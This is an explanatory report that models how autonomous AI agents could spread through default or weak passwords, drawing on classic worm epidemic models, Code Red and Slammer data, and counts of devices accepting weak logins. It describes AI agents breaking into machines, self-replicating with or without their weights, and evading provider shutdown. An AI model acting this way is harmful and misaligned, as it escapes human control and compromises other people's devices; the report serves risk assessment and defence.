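# How far autonomous AI agents could spread through weak passwords, judged by models of computer worms

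## What would it mean for AI agents to spread through weak passwords?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A virus has to attach itself to an existing file or program and travel with it, as the engineering association IEEE explains in *Worm*. Worms enter machines through flaws in software or weaknesses in the way a machine checks its users. The Morris worm of 1988 guessed users' passwords as one of its ways in. In 2016 the malware Mirai spread through cameras and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory password.

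Many worms leave behind a botnet, a set of compromised machines under one operator's control. Operators use botnets to send spam or to flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working (a denial-of-service attack). The infected machine usually keeps working, and its owner may never notice. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the Storm Worm as an example. It did no direct damage to the machines it infected, but its botnet attacked anti-spam websites and security companies.

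An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. In 2026, several research groups showed agents breaking into test machines and starting working copies of themselves there. Real networks contain many machines with weak passwords, which raises the question of how far such an agent could spread using passwords alone.

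### How a weak password differs from a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program's design or code, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. The program's maker can fix the flaw with an update, called a patch, but computer owners are often slow to install it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused worldwide disruption in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

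A weak credential is a login that is factory-set (a default credential), easily guessed, reused from another account or missing. An attacker who supplies the right name and password gets whatever rights the account has, even if the software has no flaws. On cheap devices, the factory-set account is often the administrator's.

Updating the software normally leaves the password unchanged, so somebody has to change or cancel the login itself. A manufacturer can ship an update that forces the owner to choose a new password, but the machine is still vulnerable if the new one is weak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of hidden attacks on AI agents, lists patching and revoking credentials as separate ways to break a worm's path. An attacker who guesses passwords tends to need several tries, which a machine or network can restrict with a rate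 limit, meaning any cap on how many logins, connections or model calls someone can make in a given time.

In estimating the risk from AI worms, Halstead and Righetti identify one main bottleneck, the development of "elite exploits" that work remotely, require no action by the victim, give administrator rights or higher, and are effective against more than ten million systems. A default administrator password meets the first three conditions on any machine that accepts it, and no one has to develop anything. It rarely meets the fourth, because it works only on the machines that use it. Spreading through passwords therefore already took little skill before AI, and AI cannot lower that requirement much further. If agents make this kind of spread more dangerous, it must be because they reach more machines, get into a larger share of them, or do more with each one.

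### Malware written with AI, self-replicating agents and agent fleets

People use "AI worm" for at least three things that grow in different ways.

The most familiar kind is ordinary malware that somebody wrote with a model's help, with the model playing no part after release. Halstead and Righetti study worms of this kind and exclude any that can "agentically change their code after release". If the author of such a worm gave it a fixed set of passwords, it tries only those. AI may increase the number of people able to build one, and this is the effect Halstead and Righetti consider when they ask what happens if a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers gain the ability to develop elite exploits. Once released, though, the worm spreads much as it would have if a person had written all of it.

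A self-replicating agent installs and starts a working copy of itself on another machine. Guan and colleagues, who built one in an isolated laboratory network, describe the change from conventional worms to such agents as a shift from "encoded logic" to "generated logic". A conventional worm carries methods that its author chose in advance, so it fails where the target differs from what the author expected. An agent examines the target, works out an approach and revises it after a failure. If a defender removes the weakness that a conventional worm relies on, the worm can't infect that machine, but an agent may look for another weakness.

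What the agent copies makes a large difference. It could copy its own model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a worm that carries its weights with it, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs the model on the infected machine. No company can switch off such a worm, but it needs more memory and processing power than most devices with default passwords have. The Anthropic researchers did run a model of 26 billion parameters on Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. They needed 15 boxes, each holding a piece of the model, and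 the model ran slowly.

The copy could instead call a model hosted elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that passes requests to a model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only the text files and getting the program running. This requires moving far less data than copying a set of weights, and a much weaker machine can hold the agent. But the agent then depends on whoever runs the model. A commercial provider can limit the agent's calls or close its account. Closing the account would immediately cut off every copy that uses it from the model.

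Guan and colleagues combined the two designs. Where their worm captured a machine with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models well, it installed a model there. On small devices it installed only the agent program, which sent its questions to a model on another infected machine. This matters for passwords, since a camera with a default login could then host a working copy even though no useful model would fit on it. An estimate for this design needs two counts: the machines that accept a weak credential, and the machines that can run a model for the others. (A purist might object that the small copies are no longer worms. The US government definition in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* calls for a "self-contained" program, and these copies lean on a model elsewhere. They still spread as a worm does.)

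An agent fleet consists of many agents that one operator starts and pays for, and that work in parallel without copying themselves. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals using its model Claude in cyber operations, in some of them as the "orchestrator". A fleet can take over many machines and turn them into a botnet, but the number of agents grows only when the operator starts more. Taking over twice as many machines per day requires twice as many agents and roughly twice the money. By contrast, Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost per additional infection at zero for their own worm, because the captured machines supply the computing.

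Over a short period, a large fleet of agents that don't copy themselves can probably pose a bigger threat than a single agent that does. In an invented example, a fleet of 1,000 agents each get into ten machines a day, while a self-replicating agent starts on one machine and doubles its numbers every three days. The fleet stays ahead for about eight weeks, by which time both have taken roughly 570,000 machines, assuming that nobody cleans any of them and that there are that many to take. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also more worried about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI getting out of control on its own.

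### The quantities that make up an estimate

Any estimate of how far a worm could spread starts with the susceptible population, N, which is the number of machines that a given attacker could reach and take over. N is smaller than the number of machines with weak passwords, because many of those are behind a home router or an office firewall and accept no connections from outside. N also depends on the attacker, so a worm that needs 16 gigabytes of memory has a smaller N than one that needs almost none, even if both use the same passwords.

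The infection rate, β, is how fast each infected machine finds new machines to try, multiplied by how often a login succeeds. It measures new infections per infected machine per unit of time while almost all targets are still clean. The removal rate, γ, is the share of infected machines that owners or network operators clean or disconnect per unit of time. Dividing β by γ gives the reproduction number, R0, the average number of machines that one infected machine infects early in an outbreak. The difference between β and γ determines the doubling time, which is how long the number of infected machines takes to double early in an outbreak.

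A made-up example shows how these interact. Suppose each infected machine tries 200 others a day and gets into one in a hundred, for an infection rate of two a day. If owners clean machines at a rate of one half per day, R0 is 4 and the outbreak doubles about every eleven hours. Suppose an agent in the worm's place tries a tenth as many machines, because it has to run a model at every step, but succeeds three times as often per attempt. The infection rate drops to 0.6 a day, R0 falls to 1.2, and the doubling time rises to about a week. If the agent tried a fifth fewer machines than that, the outbreak would die out.

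An agent's ability to adapt therefore helps it spread only if it gains enough extra logins, or can handle enough extra kinds of machine, to make up for the time it spends reasoning. Zhou and Freeman expect a small-model replicator to take days to double in number, which suggests that reasoning slows its spread substantially.

The experiments published so far give little evidence of how often a login would succeed. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objecting that the target machines in Anthropic's study had been "deliberately left unauthenticated". A missing password is a weak credential, so the test is somewhat relevant, but every login in that network was bound to succeed. Guan and colleagues' network did include reused passwords, according to Gizmodo's *A fundamentally new threat*. However, the team had planted weaknesses on all the machines,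 so a success rate there cannot be used to estimate the rate on the open internet.

The last quantity is what control of one machine is worth to an attacker. For an agent that carries its own model, much of that value is computing power. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers calling data-centre chips a "clear, high-value target". They add that cheap home devices might also supply enough computing power to run a capable model. An operator who wants to flood websites with traffic cares more about the machine's internet connection, and an extortionist cares about its files. A count of infected machines that mixes TV boxes with company servers can therefore be a badly misleading measure of how much the attacker has gained.

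### What an epidemic model can supply

Researchers have used the mathematics of infectious disease to model computer worms since the early 1990s. Given the number of susceptible machines and the rates of contact and cure, an epidemic model predicts how an infection will spread. Infections double at a steady pace at first, then slow down as uninfected targets run out. The model also indicates whether there will be an outbreak at all. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, then at IBM, showed that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the two rates. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites this result in its account of AI worms.

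*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this method to attacks that pass from one AI agent to another. Its model allows a cleaned agent to be infected again, which suits passwords quite well, since a machine that is cleaned but keeps the same login is as vulnerable as before. Attacks on the most resistant AI model in the study succeeded 40 percent of the time, and the calculation assumed that each infected agent makes five contacts per cycle. If operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, the infection settles at about 95 percent of the population, while the same formula gives about 37 percent if they clean half. These figures come from attacks on AI agents and don't measure how many logins would succeed, but they show how strongly the result depends on the removal rate, which is often the number people know least about.

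A worm model does not include the attacker's intent, so an AI worm released on purpose and an agent that replicates on its own initiative produce the same curve if their rates are the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 2026 paper from Palisade Research, applies its results to both cases. Whether anyone would release the worm, and what they would want from it, has to be judged separately. Halstead and Righetti treat willingness as its own factor, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed disagreed widely about the willingness of states.

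Harm per machine is missing too. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage, and Guan and colleagues put the number of systems it encrypted in the hundreds of thousands, so the damage was between $1,000 and $10,000 per system. A TV box in a botnet may cost its owner almost nothing, and the damage falls on whichever website the operator attacks. The harm can also vary widely for a single worm. An accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, with only modest code changes, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

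## How do the classic models predict a worm's spread?

The simplest epidemic model of a worm needs only the susceptible population N and the infection rate β. Let I be the number of infected machines. At the start each of them infects β others per unit of time, so together they infect βI. As the worm spreads, more of the vulnerable machines it finds already carry a copy. If it chooses targets at random, a share I/N of its finds adds nothing, and new infections come only from the remaining 1 − I/N. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

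dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−β(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half of the N machines carry the worm. The curve has the shape of a stretched S. While I is small, the term in brackets stays close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. New infections per hour reach their maximum at T.

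In a population of N machines, a worm that starts on one takes about (ln N)/β to infect half of them, but only 4.4/β to go from 10 percent to 90 percent. If β is one per day and N is a million, the worm has infected about 1,100 machines after a week, or 0.1 percent of the total. It reaches half after about two weeks, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4 days. Someone who watched only the first week could easily underestimate the worm.

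### Where the infection rate comes from

For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, β is the number of addresses that each copy tries per unit of time, multiplied by the share of addresses that have a susceptible machine behind them:

β = (addresses tried per unit of time) × N / (number of addresses).

The worms discussed below searched the older internet addressing system, which has about 4.3 billion (2^32) addresses. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) illustrates the scale with web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. If two million of them were online in July 2001, a worm looking for them had to try more than 2,000 addresses for each one it found.

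N therefore sets both the ceiling on the worm's spread and, through β, its speed. If half as many machines are vulnerable, a worm that searches at random has half as many targets and takes twice as long to double. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) observe in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that the speed of a takeover depends only on β (which they write as K), not on the number of machines. That is true of the equation if β stays fixed while N changes, but when a worm searches at random, β changes with N.

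A worm that guesses passwords can no more spread to a machine with a strong password than to an empty address. If it makes several guesses at each machine, it also tries fewer machines in an hour. The formula should then use machines tried per hour, which can be much lower than logins tried per hour.

### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red spread through a flaw in IIS, and the version that caused the large outbreak appeared on 19 July 2001. That night, Stuart Staniford posted a logistic model of it in *Code-Red* (2001), warning that this was "late night, hasty math". His 2002 paper with Paxson and Weaver also uses the model, with data on the hourly attempts that reached the network of one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service in the United States.

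Attempts were counted rather than attackers because the number of attempts on a network is proportional to the number of infected machines worldwide. This is because every copy of the worm has the same chance of hitting a given network in a given hour. The number of different attacking addresses lags behind, since each new copy takes some time to hit that network.

Staniford and colleagues got a good fit with β = 1.8 per hour, T = 11.9 (shortly before noon US Central time) and a ceiling of 510,000 attempts per hour. With these numbers, the logistic solution gives the following course for the day.

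| Central time | Share of susceptible servers infected | Attempts per hour at the observed network |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.5% | 2,700 |
| 10:00 | 3% | 16,000 |
| 11:00 | 17% | 84,000 |
| 12:00 | 54% | 278,000 |
| 13:00 | 88% | 448,000 |
| 14:00 | 98% | 499,000 |

The early doubling time is (ln 2)/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes. Fits of this kind are always somewhat imprecise. Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models* shows the same data with a curve at 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes, and reports 1.8 for a separate set of measurements.

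The fitted values roughly agree with what was measured in other ways. This check matters because a curve with three adjustable numbers will match many S-shaped data sets. The worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC, or 5:00 Central time, and infected more than 359,000 machines. In the model, with β at 1.8 per hour, the worm takes (ln 359,000)/1.8, or 7.1 hours, to spread from one machine to half of that total. The fitted T is 6.9 hours after the start.

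The infection rate can also be calculated without fitting. According to Zou and colleagues, each copy made 99 attempts at once, and an attempt that got no reply ended after 21 seconds. If every attempt ran to that limit, a copy tried about 17,000 addresses an hour. Multiplying by the 359,000 infected servers and dividing by the 4.3 billion possible addresses gives 1.4 infections per hour. This should be somewhat too low, because some attempts ended sooner and not every vulnerable server was infected that day, but it is within a quarter of the fitted value. This result is more useful than the fitted one for a worm that nobody has released yet, because it suggests that the number of vulnerable machines and the rate of attempts can give a fair estimate of β in advance.

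### Removal and the threshold

The logistic model assumes that infected machines are never cleaned, so every outbreak ends with all N machines infected. If owners instead clean or disconnect infected machines at the removal rate γ, the outcome depends on whether cleaned machines can be infected again. Code Red existed only in a computer's working memory, as Serazzi and Zanero explain, so restarting a server removed the worm but left the server open to reinfection. Installing Microsoft's patch closed the flaw permanently.

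If every cleaned machine becomes susceptible again, the model is called SIS, for susceptible, infected, susceptible:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI.

Early in the outbreak, I/N is close to zero, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The number of infected machines grows if R0 = β/γ is greater than 1 and shrinks if R0 is less than 1. When the number grows, its doubling time is ln 2/(β − γ).

Growth stops when new infections exactly balance removals, which happens when β(1 − I/N) = γ. The infection then rests at

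I = N(1 − γ/β),

or N(1 − 1/R0). It can stay there indefinitely, with owners cleaning machines every day and the worm taking back just as many.

In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a cleaned machine is immune. If S is the number of machines still susceptible, new infections occur at the rate βSI/N and removals at γI, so the outbreak grows only while S/N is above 1/R0. Since S can only fall, the number of infected machines peaks when S/N reaches 1/R0, then declines until the worm dies out. Some susceptible machines usually escape infection because the last infected machines are cleaned before the worm reaches them. The share z of machines infected at some point in the outbreak solves z = 1 − e^(−R0·z).

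| R0 | SIS: share infected at rest | SIR: share ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% |

Near the threshold, small changes in the rates have large effects. Raising R0 from 1.2 to 2 triples the resting level, while raising it from 2 to 4 increases that level by only half. Zou and colleagues object to using SIS for a single worm because a cleaned computer is more likely to be immune afterwards. This objection is fair for software flaws, but for weak passwords it depends on what owners do after cleaning, since a device reset to its factory settings may well have its factory password again.

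Even above the threshold, a worm may die out by chance. If infections and removals both happen at random at constant rates, an outbreak that begins on one machine dies out with probability 1/R0, or five times in six at R0 = 1.2. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* applies a similar calculation to malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. There, R is the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader obeys the instructions and passes them on. With ten readers and a chance of 10.7 percent, R is just above 1, and one compromised agent starts a lasting outbreak 14 percent of the time. With twenty readers, this rises to 85 percent.

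Once thousands of machines carry the worm, chance has little effect on its spread. Zou and colleagues simulated a Code Red-like worm 100 times in a population of a million machines, starting from ten infected ones. The largest and smallest outbreaks never differed by more than 0.227 percent of the population.

The SIS equation, which includes removal, can be rearranged into a logistic equation with growth rate β − γ and ceiling N(1 − γ/β). Anyone who fits an S-shaped curve to an outbreak therefore cannot tell from it whether the worm found few targets or owners cleaned up quickly.

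Code Red's return shows that a worm's growth rate can be a poor measure of how many machines it can infect. The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July, as programmed, and started again on 1 August. In Staniford (2001), *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, the same model fits the second outbreak with a rate of only 0.7 per hour. The code had not changed, so Staniford inferred that N, the number of vulnerable machines, had fallen to a little less than half of July's. The later paper put it at a little under 40 percent. But Serazzi and Zanero cite a count of 275,000 infected machines at the August peak, which is 77 percent of July's total. Removal alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because owners would have had to clean infected machines at a rate of nearly 0.7 per machine per hour.

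### When owners react and the network clogs

SIS and SIR models with constant rates leave out how people's behavior changes during an outbreak. At first nobody knows about the worm, but as people learn of it, owners patch machines it has not yet reached. The two-factor model by Zou and colleagues includes both this response and the fact that a fast worm can overload the network that carries it.

It divides the N machines into four groups. S are susceptible and I are infected. R had the worm and are now clean and immune, and Q became immune before the worm arrived. Written with β as elsewhere in this text (theirs is smaller by a factor of N), the rules are:

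dS/dt = −β(t)SI/N − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μS(I + R)/N

β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

The third line describes the spread of awareness, which has the same form as an epidemic. The more machines the worm has ever hit, the faster the remaining owners protect theirs, at a rate set by μ. The last line describes the congestion effect. For Code Red, the values were β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3, in the model's time units. With η at 3, the worm's infection rate falls to about a third of its initial value by the time 30 percent of machines are infected.

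The two-factor model is more complex because the number of Code Red attempts fell from its plateau during the last hours before midnight UTC, and a logistic curve can't fall. The two-factor curve rises and falls with the observed number of active attackers. In the logistic fit, 98 percent of all susceptible servers were infected at 19:00 UTC (14:00 Central time), while Zou and colleagues get roughly 60 percent for the same hour.

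Both curves go through much the same data. In the logistic model, the curve levels off because the worm runs short of targets, and the ceiling is set to the height that the data reached. In the two-factor model, many targets remain, but owners are removing them and the worm has slowed down. This difference matters a great deal for a forecast of harm, because the logistic model implies that the worm had infected nearly every server it could, while the two-factor model implies that two fifths of the servers were still uninfected.

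The evidence for removal is good, since more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had gone quiet before the worm's programmed stop. The evidence for congestion is weaker. A large router manufacturer reported that the flood of attempts made some of its devices run out of memory and restart, but researchers disagreed about whether internet routing as a whole had suffered. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the model's four rates to make the curve match, so the 60 percent is inferred rather than measured. They add that predicting a future worm would require a way to find these values beforehand.

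They also conclude that the traditional models will always overestimate a worm's spread. This is right if the infection rate can only fall over time, which was the case for worms that could not change after release. A worm that makes few attempts per hour would also cause little congestion, so its η should be close to zero.

### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates from several data sets that each copy infected about seven other machines per minute during the first minute.

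Slammer's published doubling time, which many later accounts repeat, is 8.5 seconds. This appears to be 1/β, the time in which an exponential grows by a factor of 2.7. At seven infections per minute, the doubling time, ln 2/β, is about 6 seconds. The published figure of 37 minutes for Code Red likewise matches 1/β at 1.6 infections per hour, and the doubling time at that rate is 26 minutes. Slammer was more than 200 times as fast as Code Red by either measure. Reducing both published figures by about 30 percent makes them comparable with a new worm's doubling time.

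The same six researchers fitted the logistic curve in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), using attack records pooled from many networks. With β = 6.7 per minute, the curve matches the data extremely well until the number of attempts abruptly levels out. The attempts levelled out because the worm had used up the bandwidth, or capacity, of its connections, not because it had run out of targets.

Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so a copy's speed depended mostly on how long the answers took. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that needed no answer, and each copy sent packets as fast as its connection allowed, which early on averaged about 4,000 per second. The worldwide total peaked after about three minutes at a little over 55 million per second. If 75,000 copies had all kept up the early pace, the total would have been 300 million, so the average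 copy had slowed to less than a fifth of its initial speed. Copies on the same network competed for the same connection, and some networks failed altogether.

For comparison, a logistic curve with β at 6.7 per minute and N at 75,000 reaches 90 percent two minutes after the first infection. The actual time is uncertain because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator hid some infected machines from the researchers' monitors. The formula for β is reasonably accurate here too. At 4,000 attempts per second, it gives 4.2 per minute for 75,000 targets and would give the fitted 6.7 for 120,000. Moore and colleagues think more than 75,000 machines were infected, perhaps considerably more.

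Removal did not affect how far Slammer spread. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but almost all the vulnerable machines had been infected long before then. Even if people had removed each infected machine after an hour on average, which would be remarkably quick, R0 would still have been about 400.

A worm that guesses passwords spreads more like Code Red than Slammer, because logging in takes an exchange of messages and can't be done with one unanswered packet. Its β is likely to be much lower than Slammer's, which leaves more time for removal to have an effect. It is also less likely to be slowed by congestion from its own traffic.

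### Who can infect whom

In all the models so far, any machine can infect any other. This was wrong for the computer viruses of the late 1980s, which travelled on floppy disks between people who knew each other. In 1991 Kephart and White put the SIS model onto a network, in which a machine could infect only those it was linked to.

They found that spread was slower and an epidemic less likely on sparse networks, where each machine has only a few links. They also studied local networks, where two machines with a common neighbour were likely to be linked to each other. White, Kephart and Chess, summarising that work in *Computer Viruses* (1995), write that growth in such conditions can be "very slow, even roughly linear". This is because a machine in the middle of an infected cluster has only infected neighbours, so all new infections come from the cluster's edge.

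White and colleagues compared this with six years of records from several hundred thousand office PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10 percent had appeared in a real incident, and those took months or years to become common. An earlier paper from the project, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributes the low percentage partly to many viruses being below the epidemic threshold, and the slow growth of the rest to local exchange of software.

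In the standard SIS model, a virus can remain rare for years only if its infection rate is barely above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found this unconvincing as an explanation, since it would be a strange coincidence if it were true of all the common viruses. Yet among 814 viruses reported between 1996 and 2000, a strain typically lasted between six and 14 months, even though antivirus software usually caught up within days or weeks. Their 2001 paper, *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, proposed that the shape of the network explained why viruses lasted so long.

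A scale-free network has no typical number of links per machine. Most machines have few links, and a small number of hubs have very many. Hubs matter because a machine at the end of a randomly chosen link is more likely to be a hub than a randomly chosen machine is. If λ is the infection rate along a single link divided by the removal rate, the network's equivalent of R0 is λ multiplied by the average of the squared number of links and divided by the average number of links. In the scale-free networks studied, the average of the squares grows without limit as the network gets larger. However small λ is, the equivalent of R0 exceeds 1 in a large enough network, so the epidemic threshold disappears.

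The infection survives, but at a very low level. For a scale-free network with an average of six links per machine, their approximate formula for the infected share is 2e^(−1/(3λ)). At λ = 0.1 the virus persists in about 7 percent of machines, and at λ = 0.05 in about one in 400. If every machine had exactly six links, the virus would die out in either case, because the threshold would be about 1/6.

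The result depends on there being no upper limit to how many links a hub can have. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* shows that the usual threshold applies on networks where machines with very many links are exponentially rare. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* adds that some scale-free networks also behave like ordinary ones, if the number of machines with many links falls off steeply enough. Any real network is finite, so its threshold will be low but not zero.

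Neither kind of network describes Code Red's spread well, because an infected server could try to infect almost any other server on the internet directly. Serazzi and Zanero mention research in which up to 5 percent of the address space in use was unreachable from some parts of the internet, but they doubt that this changes much. A worm that tries default passwords on devices open to the internet can also reach its targets directly, so random mixing is a sensible first approximation for it.

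Inside organisations, links matter again. A password reused on three servers connects only those three, which gives the worm a sparse, local network like the one in Kephart and White's model. An administrator's login that works on every machine in a company is a hub. The same worm could therefore die out in one company and infect every machine in another, even if the average number of links per machine is the same in both.

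### What the models assume

The first assumption is that N stays the same while the worm spreads. In practice, people switch servers off at night, connect new ones and patch old ones. Staniford and colleagues leave all of this out of their model, along with machines behind company firewalls. The error is probably tolerable for an outbreak that lasts a day, but if a worm takes months, the population may change considerably. The two-factor model partly relaxes the assumption by letting machines leave the susceptible group before infection, but it doesn't let any join.

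The classic models also assume that all targets are identical. A single β averages over fast and slow computers, good and bad connections, and machines that are easy or difficult to get into. The last difference causes the most trouble for passwords. If 100,000 devices accept the first login a worm tries and another 900,000 accept only one that it reaches after many attempts, the early growth comes almost entirely from the first group. Someone who fits a curve to that growth and then sets N to a million will predict that the second group is infected just as quickly, but the worm slows sharply once the easy devices are gone.

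Random mixing means that every copy searches independently and may hit any address. Code Red shows how much a worm's spread depends on this. Its first version, released six days before the big outbreak, started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine, so every copy went through the same list of addresses. The number of infected machines grew in a straight line and never became large. The second version had almost the same code, apart from a working generator and a different attack, and it infected over 359,000 machines in a day.

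Finally, the models assume that β is constant. Slammer departed from the curve because congestion lowered its infection rate, as it may have lowered Code Red's. An attacker that learned from its failures could raise β during an outbreak, which no worm in this section could do. The models also can't predict abrupt changes. Zou and colleagues note that Code Red's stop at midnight and its return on 1 August were written into its code, so people could have predicted them only by reading the program.

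## How many machines accept a default or weak password?

A model of a password-guessing worm needs a value for N, the susceptible population, but published counts that look like N can differ more than a thousandfold, mostly because they count different things. Of the many machines that anyone on the internet can reach, only some offer a login to strangers, and fewer accept a weak credential. N counts only the still smaller group that also gives whoever logs in useful control, such as the ability to run a program.

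According to the security company Forescout, Japan has 22 million devices exposed to the internet in 2026. In April 2025, a government survey that tries weak passwords on Japanese addresses found 14,667 that accepted one. The dates and methods differ, but together the figures suggest that about one exposed device in 1,500 accepts a weak password.

### Devices open to the internet

The first worldwide measurement, *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (Cui and Stolfo, 2010), covered embedded devices, which are computers built into products such as routers, printers and cameras. Cui and Stolfo searched 3.2 billion addresses for machines that answered on the web or through Telnet, an old service for typing commands into a distant machine. They identified each machine's model from its reply and, if it was one of 73 types with a publicly known factory login, tried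 only that login. They found 3.9 million devices of these types, and 540,435 of them, or 13.8 percent, accepted the login and gave full administrator control.

The 13.8 percent rate covers only models with a well-known factory password, and it varied widely by type of device. The factory login worked on 2 percent of company network equipment, 27 percent of the equipment that internet providers issue to customers, and 55 percent of video-conferencing units. The total of 540,435 is a lower bound, since somebody who guessed passwords or knew about more models would have got into more devices.

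More than 300,000 of the vulnerable devices, over half the world total, were in the networks of two internet providers in Asia. One company's choice of router settings can therefore change N substantially, and a sample that happens to include or miss such a company gives a poor estimate for the world.

In 2009, Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet* reported an early projection by the same team. The projected six million devices were 11 times the number that the team found when it scanned most of the internet. The projection was probably too high because the scanning had begun with the largest internet providers, and such networks turned out to hold most of the vulnerable devices. Cui and Stolfo's *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability* later reported more than 1.1 million vulnerable devices.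 They had developed the scanner over a year, and a count that builds up over many months can include devices that were never online at the same time.

The Internet Census of 2012 used an illegal botnet. An anonymous researcher logged in to devices that had default passwords or none, and used them to scan the rest of the internet. According to Threatpost, the researcher claimed to have ignored the traffic passing through the devices and not to have scanned the local networks behind them. Each device had to run the researcher's program to take part, so the botnet came closer than an ordinary scan to counting the machines an attacker could put to use. But no researcher could lawfully repeat it, and results from 2012 are weak evidence about today's devices.

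The best recent figures come from Japan's NOTICE programme. A 2018 legal amendment allows NICT, a state research institute, to try passwords on other people's devices under a plan that the communications minister must approve. The communications ministry (MIC) describes the arrangement in *NOTICEの実施状況及び実施計画の変更について* (2020). NICT tries several hundred combinations of username and password, some of them factory settings and others easy to guess. When a device accepts one, NICT gives its IP address to the internet provider, which warns the customer.

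MIC reported that the programme found 2,249 such addresses in its first year, which ended in March 2020. In April 2025 alone, it found 14,667, according to Masashi Eto's presentation to a government committee, *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (衛藤, 2025). The survey covered 125 million addresses that month, so about one in 8,500 accepted a weak login.

NICT also widened its tests, so this rise does not show that Japanese devices became less secure. In March 2022, it tried out a test of web logins and got into a large number of devices at one internet provider. More than 4,000 of them appeared to be the same router model, which the provider had given to its customers. These routers may have been open for years before anyone counted them.

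Fewer than 10 percent of the devices that accepted a weak web login in December 2025 were released after Japan's security standard for such devices took effect in 2019, according to Kaori Takashima (高嶋, 2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*. This percentage alone doesn't show that newer devices are safer, because it also depends on what share of all devices in use are new. If newer devices are safer, N should fall as people replace the old ones. Eto lists 57 models released since 2020 that turned up in the survey, and 45 of them had passed certification under the standard. Some let the owner put off changing the password, and others accepted a weak new one.

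### Devices inside homes

A scan from outside misses most devices behind a home router. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) therefore used scans from inside homes, provided by the antivirus company Avast. Avast's software lets customers scan their own home network, and tries about 200 common logins on the devices it finds. The results came from customers who had agreed to share them, and covered 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes in December 2018. The study also compared the home routers with a scan of the public internet for one day in January 2019.

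| Service on home routers | Offered inside the home | Accepts a weak login | Open to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telnet (typed commands) | 14.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| FTP (file transfer) | 10.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Web pages | over 93% | about 30% of TP-Link routers | 3.4% |

The percentages are shares of home routers, except that weak web logins are given as a share of routers from TP-Link, the most common manufacturer. Avast's software could check web passwords for only a few manufacturers.

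These numbers show why the four counts need to be separate. Routers often offered Telnet inside the home, but only one in 500 accepted a weak Telnet login, and few made Telnet reachable from outside. Weak FTP logins were more common, but FTP moves files, and access to it does not necessarily let an intruder run a program. The web password matters most because it usually protects the router's settings. Kumar and colleagues found 1.2 million TP-Link routers with a weak web password, or about one for every 13 homes in the study.

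A stranger could reach only a small share of these routers. If TP-Link routers showed web pages to the internet as often as other routers, about 41,000 of the 1.2 million would have been open, or one for every 380 homes. This is a calculation, not something the researchers observed. It is too high if some of the public pages were not login pages. It could be too low because TP-Link routers were open more often than other makes, and because it leaves out weak passwords on most other makes.

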